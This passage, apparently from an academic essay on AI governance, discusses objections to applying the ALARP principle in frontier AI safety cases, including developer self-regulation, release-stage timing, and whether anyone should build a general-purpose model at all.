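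These are good replies in an industry with a strong regulator, but they are much weaker where companies set their own limits and judge their own excuses, as most frontier developers still largely do. The objection mostly succeeds there, and a fault-avoidance branch would need at least an independent reviewer with the power to reject it.

The other objection is that ALARP covers only how to build a system more safely, so a developer can apply it in great detail without ever considering whether anybody should build the system. The timing of safety cases makes this worse. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, when the company has already spent the money and has a strong incentive to go ahead.

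A strict reading of ALARP includes the question of whether to develop the system at all, because removing a hazard comes before reducing it. Adler and Klaes want developers to show first that conventional software could hardly do the job. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case can come before a training run, and the EU code expects companies to decide whether to proceed with development. But Di Francesco and colleagues warn that too much pessimism can block advances that would benefit society.

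For a general-purpose model, though, "could something safer do the job?" has no clear answer, because the model has no single job. The company that wants to build it is also poorly placed to decide whether the model's benefits justify a risk to everybody else. The ethical part of the BIG argument at least requires an explicit account of who benefits and who is put at risk, and Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to let panels drawn from different groups help decide how much risk is acceptable. Either could lead to a decision that nobody should build the model yet, but only if somebody other than the developer can enforce it.
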